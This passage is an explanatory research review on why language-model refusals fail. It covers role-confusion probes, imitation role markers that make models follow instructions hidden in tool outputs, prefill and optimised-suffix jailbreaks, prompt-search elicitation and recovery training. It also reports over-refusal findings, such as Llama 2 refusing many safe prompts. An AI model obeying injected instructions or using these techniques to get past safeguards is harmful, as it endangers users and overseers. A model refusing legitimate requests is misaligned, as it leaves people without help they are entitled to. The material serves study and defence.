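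An invented example with two roles shows how a probe can learn from tags and still respond to style. The probe computes a score for each token, and the function σ turns the score into a probability, so a score of 0 gives 50 per cent. Assistant tags add 1 to the score and user tags subtract 1. Web text in a neutral style adds nothing, so the probe gives it a 73 per cent probability of being assistant text inside assistant tags and 27 per cent inside user tags.

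Suppose a sentence in the assistant's usual style, such as "Here's a simple loaf to start with", adds 3 to the probe's score. Inside user tags, its score is 3 − 1 = 2, which gives an 88 per cent probability of being assistant text. The probe could not have learned to associate this style with the assistant during training, because the same texts appeared under every tag, so the style must move the model's activations in the same direction as the assistant tags do. In the gardening conversation, the tags made even less difference than in this example.

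One conversation is weak evidence, so Ye and colleagues repeated the test on four open models of roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters, using user text from 200 real conversations. Even inside tool tags, this text scored 76 to 88 per cent as user text and at most 20 per cent as tool text. They call this effect role confusion and found that it predicts whether attacks succeed, both for harmful chat requests and for instructions hidden in tool outputs.

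Position also affects the scores. The probability that a token belongs to the system message fell steadily with the token's distance from the start of the text, and inserting system tags did not restore it. This could explain why instructions in long system messages lose some of their influence.

Ye and colleagues go beyond their results when they conclude that the model's internal representation has no boundary between roles. A probe reads only part of the activations, so two texts can get the same role score even if the model represents the difference between their tags elsewhere. The probes do show that style can strongly affect a signal that tags also affect. Finding out whether the model uses other information about the tags requires testing its behaviour.

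### Shortcuts in role learning

Developers can train models to give system messages priority over user messages, but good test results after such training may be misleading. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 system messages with rules for when to refuse certain requests, such as those for legal advice. They then added an instruction to ignore those limits to either the system message or the user message. A model that separates roles should give the instruction more weight when it is in the system message, since the developer who set the limits can also lift them.

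Before the additional training, the model refused every time when the instruction was in the user's message and 74 per cent of the time when it was in the system message. After training on data about which role has priority, it refused 99.8 per cent of the time when the instruction was in the user's message and 99.2 per cent when it was in the system message. In a test with only user messages, the model would have seemed safe both before and after this training. The comparison suggests that the training taught the model to refuse this kind of instruction regardless of who gave it.

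In a more controlled experiment, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on about 2,300 examples. Each had a task in the system message and a user message that could be read either as input for that task or as a new instruction. For example, if the system message asks whether the answer to a question would be a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical, and the user writes "What if humans could live forever?", the correct response is "Hypothetical". The model learned to respond this way, but when the researchers swapped the contents of the two messages, its responses stayed largely the same. It had apparently learned to treat certain kinds of task as instructions wherever they appear.

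Adding swapped examples to the training data reduced this problem. On one set of attempts to override the system message, the model responded correctly 72 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent without the swapped examples. But the model had also learned to prioritise the text nearest the start. In one test, adding a few general sentences before the main system instruction cut its success rate from 100 per cent to below 50 per cent.

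To check that distance caused the failure, Wang and colleagues changed only the position numbers that give the model the order of its tokens. As they moved the instruction's numbers further from the start, the model gradually stopped treating the same words as an instruction.

Wang and colleagues' remedy uses the same position numbers. If the system message ends at position 8, the user's message would normally start at position 9, but they add a fixed gap d, so it starts at d + 9. This helped the model separate the roles. The software sets the position numbers, so someone who can only type text can't directly imitate the gap. Wang and colleagues think one cause of the shortcuts is that ordinary templates mark the boundary between roles too weakly, and the gap addresses this.

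### Content and structure

Models also use cues other than style and position. Edelman and colleagues divide the cues into content, which includes meaning and writing style, and structure, which includes markers, labels and layout. For instance, a short instruction is probably from a user, while a long block of structured data is probably from a tool. Structure can identify the sender correctly if the model follows only the real markers, but imitation markers can mislead a model that follows any similar text.

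Edelman and colleagues compared the two cues by giving models a conversation and asking whether the message containing a particular phrase was a tool result. To make the content misleading, they put the text of several real messages inside one message, without imitation markers. To make the structure misleading, they filled the messages with random web text, so the content gave no clue, and added imitation markers. They tried several kinds of marker on each model and reported the most effective.

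Misleading content hardly ever fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but misleading structure did. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with misleading content than with misleading structure. These findings count against an explanation based on style alone. But they do not show which cues each model relies on in general, because the results changed with the question's wording and a model may use different cues in other situations.

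Combining the cues was more effective. In one test, six commercial models received tool outputs containing instructions in imitation user messages. The models followed these instructions 63 to 104 per cent as often as they followed the same ones from the real user. Edelman and colleagues did not filter the tool outputs, though some real systems do. They cite earlier work in which Zhan and colleagues found that imitation markers were less effective than real special tokens on open models. The two findings are compatible, since an imitation can work well and still be less effective than the real marker.

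### How training can move the weakness

If models use both cues, teaching them to ignore misleading content may only make them rely more on structure. Edelman and colleagues tested this in a toy setting with small two-layer transformers. Each role's tokens were sampled from its own distribution, so some tokens were more common in user messages and others in tool messages. The model had to predict the assistant's tokens, whose distribution depended on whether the previous message came from a user or a tool.

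The training imitated the stages of real model development. In the first stage, 90 per cent of the conversations had no role labels or separators, and the rest had them in ordinary tokens. The second stage used special tokens to mark roles, and the content of each message always matched its marked role. In the third stage, half of the conversations had a message whose content came from the wrong role's distribution, and the model learned to respond according to the message's true role.

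After the second stage, misleading content fooled the model but misleading structure did not. After the third stage, the pattern reversed. Imitations that combined both cues worked after both stages, though slightly less often after the third. By then, the model's attention had also moved from the content of nearby messages to role labels, including false ones.

A simplified version of a formula by Edelman and colleagues shows why this can happen:

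score = (1 − w) × C + w × r

The model treats a message as coming from a user if the score is positive and from a tool if it is negative. C is positive if the words resemble user text and negative if they resemble tool text. The value of r is 1 if the latest label marks the text as a user's and −1 if it marks it as a tool's. The weight w, between 0 and 1, sets how much the model relies on structure. The table applies the formula to four invented messages, all from a tool, so the correct score is always negative.

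| Tool message | C | r | Score when content dominates (w = 0.2) | Score when structure dominates (w = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −2 | −1 | −1.8 | −1.1 |
| Misleading content | 2 | −1 | 1.4 | −0.7 |
| Misleading structure | −2 | 1 | −1.4 | 0.7 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 1.8 | 1.1 |

Raising w corrects the error on misleading content but causes an error on misleading structure. All four scores in the last column would be negative if r came only from real markers. But the second and third training stages contained no imitation markers, so the safer rule of following only real markers would perform no better in those stages than following any marker. The first stage had also taught the model that ordinary tokens can be labels.

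Edelman and colleagues then fine-tuned a real model, Qwen3.5-27B, to identify who sent a message. They trained one version on examples of misleading content and the other on examples of misleading structure. The table shows each version's accuracy on kinds of imitation that were not in the training data.

| Test | Original model (%) | Trained on misleading content (%) | Trained on misleading structure (%) |
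|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Misleading content | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Imitation of Qwen's own markers | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Imitation of other markers | 0 | 36.2 | 100 |

Each kind of training worked well against the imitation it targeted but helped little against the other. This supports the warning that a model can pass tests on misleading content and still be vulnerable to misleading structure. The results do not reproduce the reversal in the toy model, because misleading structure already fooled Qwen every time. Training on content even helped somewhat with markers from other templates. The idea that safety training makes commercial models rely more on structure is therefore still a hypothesis.

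### Detecting a mismatch between roles

The software that runs a chat model fills in the template, so it has a record of each message's true role. It can compare that role with the one a probe predicts from the model's activations. If the probe classifies part of a tool output as user text, the software can flag that text before the model acts on it.

Edelman and colleagues first tried to detect imitations by asking the model who had sent a passage. Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B attributed clean tool outputs correctly but misattributed every imitation in the test, so their answers could be used to detect the imitations. When the tool output also included instructions on how to answer the question, this method caught none of the imitations in Gemma and 25 per cent in Qwen, while a role probe still caught all of them.

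Ye and colleagues trained their probe on single messages of ordinary web text, while Edelman and colleagues used whole conversations made of random tokens. The random tokens contained no useful clues about style, so Edelman and colleagues' probe had to learn from structure and its effects on the model's activations. Their probe scores every token in a tool output, and the program uses the highest score because an average would let someone hide a short imitation in a large amount of ordinary text.

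In both models, the probe detected more than 99 per cent of the imitations with no false alarms on the test data. It also did better than probes that Edelman and colleagues had trained on examples of imitations. The test included only imitations that had worked on the model at least once in eight attempts, which is reasonable for a warning system but leaves out harmless imitations that failed every time. The test did not include a search for text that works on the model while keeping the probe's score low.

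Probes closer to the original design have given weaker results. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) adapted the method of Ye and colleagues to measure how much untrusted text resembled a system message in a Qwen and a Gemma model. The scores ranged from 0.63 to 0.82, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper describes this test as exploratory, and it used different roles and attacks, so the training data does not explain the whole gap. The results show that a role signal can exist in a model without being a reliable detector.

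A role probe can't detect an attack that doesn't change the apparent role. The probe of Edelman and colleagues also distinguishes only tool text from user and assistant text. A developer would need a probe that distinguishes user text from assistant text to find assistant-like text in a user's message.

### From tool outputs to refusals

Much of this evidence concerns whether a model follows an instruction, which is different from whether it refuses a harmful request. An instruction in a tool output gains authority if the model treats it as the user's. But a person typing in a chat window already has that authority, and the model may still refuse. Edelman and colleagues separated these questions by comparing each imitation with the same request from the real user. If the model refused both, they did not count the refusal as resistance to the imitation.

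To displace a refusal in an ordinary chat, a prefix would therefore have to imitate a role other than the user. It might resemble a system message that changes the rules, or the start of the assistant's own response. If the model treats the words "Lesson 1: Flour" in a user's message as something the assistant has already written, they could act like a weak prefill. The model would then be more likely to continue the lesson, to stay consistent with the earlier text. This explanation combines results from separate experiments, and it remains an inference for prefixes that imitate the assistant's format.

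The chat experiments by Ye and colleagues give more direct evidence about refusals. The user's message included text that resembled the model's own reasoning and argued for complying with a harmful request. When another model reworded this text to remove the style but keep the argument, the attack success rate fell from 61 to 10 per cent. The main tests used OpenAI models that write out their reasoning, so the result may not apply equally to models without a separate reasoning role.

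This view explains prefixes that contain role labels, copied message boundaries or text in the distinctive style of another role better than it explains plain educational wording. A user can write or request a lesson without imitating another role, and such wording may affect the response by suggesting a kind of document. But because assistants often write lessons, a lesson heading might also make text look more like the assistant's. If a heading removes a refusal while a role probe still classifies the heading as user text, role confusion is an unlikely cause.

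## The view that a prefix changes what kind of text the model expects

On the fourth view, a prefix displaces a refusal or disclaimer by making the model expect one of the many kinds of text that rarely contain apologies or warnings. Language models learn from ordinary text, before any safety training, to predict questions and short answers after a worksheet's title and ingredients after a recipe's title. A lesson heading can therefore affect a response even if the model still treats it as the user's own words. If this view is right, a search for text that makes a certain response likely should often find text that commonly comes before such a response.

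### Elicitation as prediction in reverse

A language model takes a prompt x and gives a probability p(y|x) to each possible continuation y. Elicitation is the inverse problem. It starts with a continuation y and looks for the prompt that makes it most likely:

x* = argmax p(y | x)

Here "argmax" means the x for which the probability is highest. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, studied this problem by having a second language model propose prompts for a given target text. If the search only maximises p(y|x), the best prompt may be gibberish, and the search may find the same trick every time. For the target "over the lazy dog", both "Repeat after me: over the lazy dog" and "The quick brown fox jumps" work well, but a search for the single best prompt would find only one.

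Li and colleagues therefore added a term for fluency and another for diversity. Let q(x) be the probability that the search proposes prompt x for the target y, and let p(x) be the probability that the target model gives to x as a piece of text. With equal weights, the search maximises the average, over the prompts it proposes, of

log p(y|x) + log p(x) − log q(x)

The first term favours prompts that work. The second favours fluent prompts, because ordinary sentences are more probable than gibberish. The third favours diversity, because its average is highest when the search spreads its proposals over many prompts.

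Bayes' rule shows what this search finds. Since p(y|x) × p(x) = p(x|y) × p(y), the average equals

log p(y) − KL( q(x) ‖ p(x|y) )

The search cannot change log p(y), and a KL divergence is never negative, so the average is highest when the divergence is zero. This happens when q(x) equals p(x|y), the posterior distribution over prompts, which gives the probability that each prompt came before the target, given that the target appeared. The two extra terms therefore make the search look for text that plausibly led to the target, rather than whatever text makes the target most probable, however strange.

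The match with the posterior is exact only if all the terms have equal weight. Li and colleagues gave fluency much less weight than the other terms in their tests on web text, so the prompts they found are only a rough guide to the posterior.

### Kinds of prompt that the search found

These tests used 4,096 passages and Llama 3.1 8B, a base model, so there were no refusals to displace. The search ran in several rounds, each penalising the kinds of prompt found in earlier rounds.

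The prompts from the first round mostly repeated the passage they were meant to produce. For a passage about red pandas, one prompt contained almost the whole text. Prompts from the second round often began with a list of facts under labels such as "Common names", "Size" and "Weight". One of the names was "Congo Red Panda", although red pandas live in Asia, so the format may have mattered more than accuracy. In the third round, the passage followed naturally from the prompt. For example, a news item about a study of red pandas led into a description of the animal.

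Other prompts worked like headings. For the target "most inexhaustible source of magic", one prompt introduced a famous quotation from J. K. Rowling and included its first few words.

Repetition worked better than the alternatives. The target's average log-probability, where values closer to 0 are better, was −0.92 in the first round, −1.41 in the second and −1.26 in the third. The search therefore turned to lists and continuations only after repetition was penalised. This counts against the idea that changing the kind of text is usually the most effective way to elicit a response.

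Two examples from a test with false beliefs fit the idea better. The search now targeted the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B and looked for prompts that would make the model support a common misconception. For the belief that the colour red angers bulls, the search found a question about the visual and auditory cues that matadors use. The model answered in the style of a guide to bullfighting and wrote that the cape's movement and colour stimulate the bull's instinct to chase.

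For the belief that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires, the search found the start of a first-person horror story. The model continued it by describing an enzyme in the vampire's saliva that alters the victim's DNA. Such an explanation is normal in a horror story, though it would be a strange mistake in a biology answer.

### A worksheet and a chat

A single line can indicate what kind of text it came from. Suppose that 1 per cent of the texts a model might be reading are worksheets, 90 per cent are chats and 9 per cent are something else. The line "Answer: photosynthesis" has a different probability in each kind. The probability of each kind given the line (its posterior) is that kind's share of the texts (its prior) multiplied by the probability of the line in that kind, divided by the sum of these products for all three kinds.

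| Kind of text | Prior | Probability of the line | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worksheet | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.002 | 69% |
| Chat | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 | 31% |
| Other | 0.09 | 0.0001 | 0.000009 | 0.3% |

Worksheets are rare, but the line is so much more common in them than in other text that a worksheet is the most likely source. A search for fluent text that could come before this line should therefore often produce the start of a worksheet.

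Suppose the prompt contains a heading that has a probability of 0.3 in worksheets and 0.001 in other kinds of text. By the same arithmetic, the probability that the text is a worksheet rises from 1 to 75 per cent. If the heading affects the next line only by indicating the kind of text, the probability of "Answer: photosynthesis" rises from 0.003 to 0.15.

A refusal becomes less likely for the same reason. If refusals follow a certain request in 10 per cent of chats but in only 0.01 per cent of other texts, the heading lowers the probability of a refusal from 9 to about 2 per cent. This calculation does not depend on how harmful the request is or on the speaker's role.

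The template around every message gives a real chat model strong evidence that the text is a chat. A worksheet heading in the user's message is unlikely to outweigh that evidence, but it can still change what kind of reply the model predicts. A reply in the form of a worksheet may be less likely to open with an apology than one in the form of advice.

### Why a search may return garbled text

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible strings of 20 tokens, and very few of them are readable. So if a search scores strings only by p(y|x), the best one is likely to be unreadable. The table compares three invented prompts for the line "Answer: photosynthesis". It takes the heading's effect from the worksheet example.

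| Prompt | Probability as text, p(x) | Probability of the line, p(y given x) | Share of the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garbled string | 10⁻³⁰ | 0.99 | almost 0 |
| Instruction to repeat the line | 10⁻⁶ | 0.95 | 6% |
| Worksheet heading | 10⁻⁴ | 0.15 | 94% |

A search without a fluency term would return the garbled string, while one that followed the posterior would usually return the heading, which is much less effective but much more common. So whether an optimised prefix looks like a lesson depends partly on how the researchers set up the search.

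Melamed and colleagues searched for garbled strings with the same effect as ordinary sentences, then removed one token at a time from those strings and measured how much the model's continuations changed. In most cases a single token had far more influence than the rest. It was often a punctuation mark, and nouns were the most common type of word overall. Natural prompts depended on punctuation and nouns in a similar way.

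The optimised strings differed more clearly in how rare their tokens were. For the two models whose training text the researchers could inspect, the strings contained more tokens that were rare in that text. They also drew more evenly on the vocabulary, whereas ordinary writing repeats a few common words. Melamed and colleagues suggest that models learn less about rare tokens, which may make those tokens more useful to a search, but they did not test this.

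Some garbled strings still contain hints about the kind of text to expect. One ordinary prompt asked for the web address of a book recommendation website, and the garbled string with a similar effect included "books" and "URL". Removing "URL" changed the continuation more than removing any other token except the final punctuation. The third most influential token was a colon with two asterisks, which often ends a bold label. This single example suggests that a string people can't read can still give a model some of the same information as a heading.

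The internal evidence is more mixed. The probes that separated optimised strings from natural prompts did little better than chance at separating two sets of natural prompts. In chat models, Melamed and colleagues found that the predictions read from the early layers were similar for a string and its natural counterpart, diverged in the middle layers and became similar again in the last few. A garbled string can therefore lead to much the same prediction as a sentence through different internal processing. These experiments used models with up to three billion parameters and strings that imitated harmless prompts, so they do not show how a garbled string displaces a refusal.

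### A theorem about prompts

The worksheet example treats a model's predictions as a mixture of different kinds of text, whose weights change with the prompt. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, used such a mixture to prove a general result about unwanted behaviour. They write the model's distribution over texts as

P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

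P₋ is a badly behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of the bad component before any prompt. After a prompt s, the odds of the bad component are

α / (1 − α) × P₋(s) / P₊(s)

A prompt that is much more typical of P₋ than of P₊ therefore moves the model towards P₋. In the bread example, P₋ could be the kind of text that contains bread recipes, and P₊ the kind that contains refusals to give them.

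The theorem has three assumptions. First, α must be greater than zero. Second, when sentences are scored for behaviour from −1 (worst) to 1 (best), the bad component's average score must stay at or below some negative number γ after every prompt. Third, the two components must remain distinguishable. However much text has already come from P₋, the average KL divergence between their predictions for the next sentence must be greater than some fixed number β.

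Under these assumptions, for any small number ε, there is a prompt after which the average score of the model's next sentence is below γ + ε. The number of sentences it needs is at most about

(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

The prompt length grows only with the logarithm of 1/α because each sentence multiplies the odds. Suppose the recipe component has a weight of one in a million and β is 5, at the low end of the range that Wolf and colleagues estimated for real models. A typical sentence from the recipe component multiplies its odds by at least e⁵, or about 148. After three sentences the odds are about 3 to 1 in favour of recipes, and after four they are about 485 to 1. With ε = 0.1, the formula guarantees a suitable prompt of about four sentences. If training reduced the weight to one in a trillion, about seven sentences would be enough.

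The theorem requires a component that stays bad and that the preceding text can make more likely. It is often summarised as saying that a prompt can elicit any behaviour with a non-zero probability, which is too strong. If a model writes a bad sentence 1 per cent of the time, whatever comes before it, no prompt can raise that probability. The theorem also concerns only the next sentence, so it does not guarantee a complete harmful answer, and it does not cover outside filters or changes to the model's activations.

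Wolf and colleagues could not extract the components of a real model, so in place of P₋ they used a copy of Llama 2 13B Chat that they had trained to show an unwanted trait. When the trait was a lack of agreeableness, about three sentences of the copy's writing were enough to bring it out in the original chat model, roughly as the theory predicted. In the same experiment, β was about five times smaller for the base model. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that RLHF makes unwanted behaviour rarer but also easier to distinguish from good behaviour, so each sentence of the prompt has more effect.

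The theorem supports the idea that text typical of a response can elicit that response. It does not imply that the text will be educational, since horror stories or insults could elicit other target responses.

### Conflicts and gaps in refusal training

Refusal training should counteract some of these expectations by making the model refuse a harmful request whatever kind of text surrounds it. In *Jailbroken* (2023), Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt proposed two reasons why this training often fails. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, which developers have since replaced, but researchers still use their two explanations.

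Wei and colleagues called the first reason competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. For example, a user may add a harmless-looking instruction to begin the response a certain way. The model has learned to follow such instructions, and once it has begun that way, a refusal would be unlikely to follow. The wording of the opening mattered in their tests, and GPT-4 no longer gave the harmful answers when they replaced an enthusiastic opening with "Hello!"

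The second reason is mismatched generalisation. A model learns language from a huge and varied body of text, but its safety training covers a much narrower range. It may therefore understand a request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse requests in that form. One example from Wei and colleagues is a request for an article in the style of a particular website. The model may know the style from its original training but may never have seen such a request refused.

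An educational frame, which presents a request as part of teaching or study, could belong to either category. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) lists "for educational purposes" under competing objectives because the phrase strengthens the model's tendency to be helpful. But if the safety training data included few harmful requests with educational wording, that gap could have the same effect.

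The two explanations imply different fixes. If the problem is a gap in the training data, adding refusals of harmful requests framed as lessons should help without making other answers much worse. If the objectives conflict, the same examples may also make the model less willing to help teachers. Assigning a prompt to one category does not establish which explanation is right.

### Refusal triggers

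In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) define a refusal trigger as the wording left in a harmful training example once the explicit signs of harm are removed. In one of their examples, the harmful request is to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents from an office, and the trigger is a request to open a filing cabinet and retrieve documents legally. A model trained on a narrow set of refusals that includes the first request may also refuse the second, because the two share most of their wording.

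To test this, Xue and colleagues took a version of Llama 3 that rarely refused requests and trained it on refusals. They then gave it the triggers from the training data and three sets of rewordings, each less similar to the originals than the one before. All the requests were harmless, so every refusal was a mistake.

| Harmless request | Refused before training (%) | Refused after training on refusals only (%) | Refused after training on refusals and ordinary answers (%) |
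|---|---|---|---|
| Original trigger | 3.6 | 100 | 71.4 |
| Same details in other words | 3.2 | 100 | 70.6 |
| Slightly changed meaning | 3.2 | 99.6 | 64.3 |
| Several details dropped | 2.0 | 96.4 | 45.4 |

When the training data included ordinary answers, the model refused less often as the wording of requests became less like the harmful examples. Changing the words while keeping the details made almost no difference, so the model had learned more than a list of words. The last set of requests was also more general, which may partly explain its lower refusal rate. Xue and colleagues detected refusals by looking for stock phrases, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

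Changing the training data gave stronger evidence that triggers cause mistaken refusals. The model refused 96 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems when the ordinary answers in its training data came from about 22,000 general examples, but 1 per cent when they came from 248 examples based on the triggers. The attack success rate on one set of harmful requests rose from 1.4 to 8.0 per cent, so the model also lost some useful refusals.

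Kim and Kim showed that even a single word can become a cue for refusal. They trained models on harmful requests containing "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" or "shoot". All the responses explained the problem with the request, but in each version of the experiment only the responses for one of the words also began with a stock refusal. When that word was "shoot", the model answered 72 per cent of harmless requests containing it, compared with 88 per cent for a model trained without stock refusals. It answered harmless requests containing "drug", "kill" or "steal" about as often as that model did, but answered fewer of those containing "money".

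Both the word and the fixed opening mattered. Kim and Kim replaced the stock refusal with "Thank you for asking!" before every explanation. The model then answered only 44 per cent of the harmless requests that sound dangerous, compared with 71 per cent without a fixed opening. A repeated format can therefore strengthen a crude rule even when it contains no refusal.

Educational wording could make a refusal less likely if it replaces such cues with others that usually come before answers. Suppose the wording of a bread request gives log-odds of 2 for a refusal, or a probability of 88 per cent. If a classroom phrase adds −3, the log-odds fall to −1 and the probability to 27 per cent, although the request is still about bread.

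Rewording a request can remove a cue, whereas a prefix leaves the request unchanged and can only outweigh its cues or change how the model interprets them. Evidence from reworded requests therefore applies only indirectly to optimised prefixes.

### What an educational frame changes

The clearest test of an educational frame is *DeflectBench* (Kanke, 2026), which asked four recent models to write misleading replies to 80 claims, such as that Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup. A reply might attack the speaker, raise someone else's wrongdoing or change the subject. Kanke wrote several versions of the request by hand and collected almost 24,000 responses. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3 almost never refused, so no frame could make much difference. The table shows the refusal rates of the other two models.

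| How the request was presented | Claude Opus 4.7 (%) | GPT-5.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 37.6 | 32.8 |
| For a political campaign | 85.2 | 100.0 |
| With a stated aim to manipulate | 66.2 | 99.9 |
| As examples for debate students | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| As a choice among three fallacies | 0.8 | 1.3 |

The claims themselves mattered much less. Averaged over models and requests, refusal rates for individual claims ranged only from 19 to 30 per cent. Kanke concludes that refusals depended on surface features of the request, which is consistent with the work on refusal triggers.

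The frame also changed the answers. When the request was for debate students, 89 to 99 per cent of each model's responses named the fallacy they contained. This is what one would expect if the model had started writing a different kind of text, and an explanation based only on the opening words does not predict it. A fall in refusals therefore overstates any loss of safety, because a labelled fallacy is less useful for deceiving people.

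The last row of the table makes it harder to attribute the drop in refusals to the educational framing. Asking the model to choose among three fallacies removed almost as many refusals, although that request did not mention students. Claude still added substantial disclaimers to 75.5 per cent of its responses to this request, so warnings had mostly replaced the refusals. Kanke notes that the versions differed in several respects at once, including the model's role, the format and the stated purpose. The experiment therefore shows that presentation can matter a great deal, but it cannot identify which of these differences was responsible.

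Tests on research misconduct suggest that overt signs of harm affect whether models refuse. In *SciIntBench* (2026), models refused on average 79.4 per cent of the most openly worded requests, but only 28.3 per cent of the most covert ones. Newer models usually refused more often than older ones, but the gap between open and covert requests remained. Some covert requests may have been more ambiguous, in which case fewer refusals would be appropriate.

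A better-sounding purpose does not always make models much less likely to refuse. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026) reports an experiment that changed the stated goal of 13 requests from misleading others to improving a document. The refusal rate across eight models fell only from 44.2 to 41 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance with so few requests. When asked, the models still identified at least 94 per cent of the reworded requests in the study as misconduct. The new goal may have had little effect because the requests still contained other signs of misconduct.

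In computer security, too, *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) found that context about the user affected some models more than others, so the effect of an educational frame may also vary by model.

### Why the frame is often legitimate

A model that ignored educational context would refuse many reasonable requests. Teachers need examples of bad arguments, and students ask about crimes, drugs and wars. Researchers call such refusals over-refusal, which *Discern Truth from Falsehood* defines as a tendency to reject harmless prompts that superficially resemble harmful ones.

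*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests for this problem with 250 safe prompts of ten types. Some ask for definitions ("What is armed robbery?"), some concern historical events, and others place a dangerous-sounding act in a safe context such as a video game. It also includes 200 unsafe prompts with similar wording, so a model cannot do well by answering everything.

Llama 2 70B, with the system prompt that Meta originally recommended, fully refused 38 per cent of the safe prompts and partly refused another 22 per cent. It fully refused 40 per cent of the definitions, 32 per cent of the historical questions and 96 per cent of the safe contexts. Asked how to kill someone in the game *Call of Duty*, it acknowledged the context but still refused, replying that it could not help "whether in a video game or in real life". Without the system prompt, full refusals fell to 14 per cent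 overall, but the model still refused 60 per cent of the safe contexts.

Röttger and colleagues attribute these mistakes to lexical overfitting, in which the model reacts too strongly to particular words. GPT-4 did much better, fully refusing 6.4 per cent of the safe prompts, but over-refusal has not disappeared. Saebo and colleagues found that five of seven closed models refused every unsafe security request, but also refused 28 to 62 per cent of the safe ones.

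Training a model to take context into account should reduce such mistakes, but it also gives false context more influence. A chat model usually cannot check whether a user is a teacher, but it can judge what the answer would enable someone to do. A definition of armed robbery is harmless whoever asks for it. A teaching context is a reason to explain a subject or label an example, but it does not make dangerous instructions safer.

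### Whether searches favour educational text

Few results show directly what kinds of text a search tends to find when its target is a harmful answer. Li and colleagues' examples for such targets mostly use role-play or instructions about repetition and format. Some mention a tutorial, but the original request had already asked for one. Melamed and colleagues found garbled text, and their targets were harmless. Kanke's frame was educational, but a person wrote it.

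The nearest evidence is the headings and lists of facts that Li and colleagues found for harmless passages. These show that a search can exploit the format of a text, at least in a base model when the search penalises repetition, but they do not show that educational formats are especially good at displacing refusals.

The choice of target could also produce lesson-like prefixes even if safety training played no role. "Lesson 1: Flour" is more common in lessons than in most other texts, so a search for fluent prefixes that produce this opening should tend to find lesson-like prompts. If the target were "Dear baker", the same search might find letters.

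An experiment could separate these effects by running the same prompt search on a base model and its aligned version, with target openings in several styles. People who did not know which model or target each prompt came from would sort the prompts by kind. If prompts resembling lessons appeared mainly for lesson-like targets, and equally often for both models, ordinary text prediction would be enough to explain them. If they appeared more often for the aligned model whatever the target's style, that would suggest that educational wording probably has a particular effect on refusals.

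## What attempts to strengthen refusals show about the cause

Researchers can also compare the explanations by checking which changes to a model keep it refusing. If refusal depends on the first few words, training on later parts of a response should help. If the model detects harm but doesn't refuse, linking detection more closely to refusal should help.

A lower attack success rate alone is weak evidence for either explanation, because any training that makes refusals more common will lower it. Suppose the bread model, with a lesson heading in the prompt, refuses 35 per cent of bread requests and 2 per cent of soup requests. Training that adds 3 to the log-odds of refusing anything raises these rates to 92 and 29 per cent. The heading now rarely prevents the model from refusing bread requests, but the model is no better at telling bread from soup. A good test therefore also measures how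 often the model refuses harmless requests, and compares the repair with plain refusal training on the same data.

### Training a model to recover

If refusal is decided in the first few words, a model should be able to learn to stop a harmful answer by training on answers that start badly. Qi and colleagues made 256 such examples by putting the start of a harmful answer before a refusal. With bread recipes standing in for harmful content, an example would read "Lesson 1: Flour and I cannot help with bread recipes". Only the refusal was a training target, so the model did not learn to write the harmful start. Half of the time they left out the harmful start, and otherwise it was 1 to 100 tokens long. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on these examples and on its own answers to ordinary requests, which helped preserve its usefulness.

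| Test | Attack success before (%) | Attack success after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill of 5 harmful tokens | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| Prefill of 40 harmful tokens | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| Optimised suffix, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| Optimised suffix, AdvBench requests | 65.6 | 19.0 |
| Changed sampling settings, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9 | 11.3 |

The model's predictions late in harmful answers also diverged much more from the base model's. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, fell only from 51.8 to 49.5 per cent.

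The success of so few examples supports the argument that ordinary training seldom rewards recovery from a bad start, because each example pairs a bad start with a refusal, a combination the model would almost never produce by itself.

Recovery partly extends to longer harmful starts. When Zhang and colleagues gave 500-token harmful starts to a version of Gemma-2-9B-IT with this kind of training, it refused 47 to 61 per cent of requests, depending on the test set, while the original model refused at most 1.3 per cent. But 50 steps of further training on ordinary instructions cut the trained version's refusal rate after 100-token starts from 90 to 10 per cent.

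Protecting the opening also helps, as the same view predicts. The penalty that Qi and colleagues used against harmful fine-tuning also worked when the data was harmless. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarise conversations raised its rate of harmful responses from 1.5 to 23.4 per cent without the penalty, but only to 3.2 per cent with it, and the summaries scored nearly as well.

### A refusal after every token

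One recovery per example may be too few. Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, examined how Llama 3 70B Instruct responded to 800 attack prompts. In 441 of its 443 refusals, the refusal word came within the first five tokens. Their method, Decoupled Refusal Training or DeRTa, adds a second target to recovery training. For a request q, a harmful answer h and a refusal r, it minimises

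−log P(r | q, h₁…hₖ) − Σₜ log P("sorry" | q, h₁…hₜ₋₁)

The first term trains the model to refuse once, after k tokens of the harmful answer. The sum trains it to output "sorry" at every position in that answer, so a 200-token answer provides 200 examples of stopping.

Researchers tested each part separately on Llama 3 70B. In the completion test, they gave the model the request as text to continue, without the chat template. In the coding test, the harmful content appeared only as the model completed a program.

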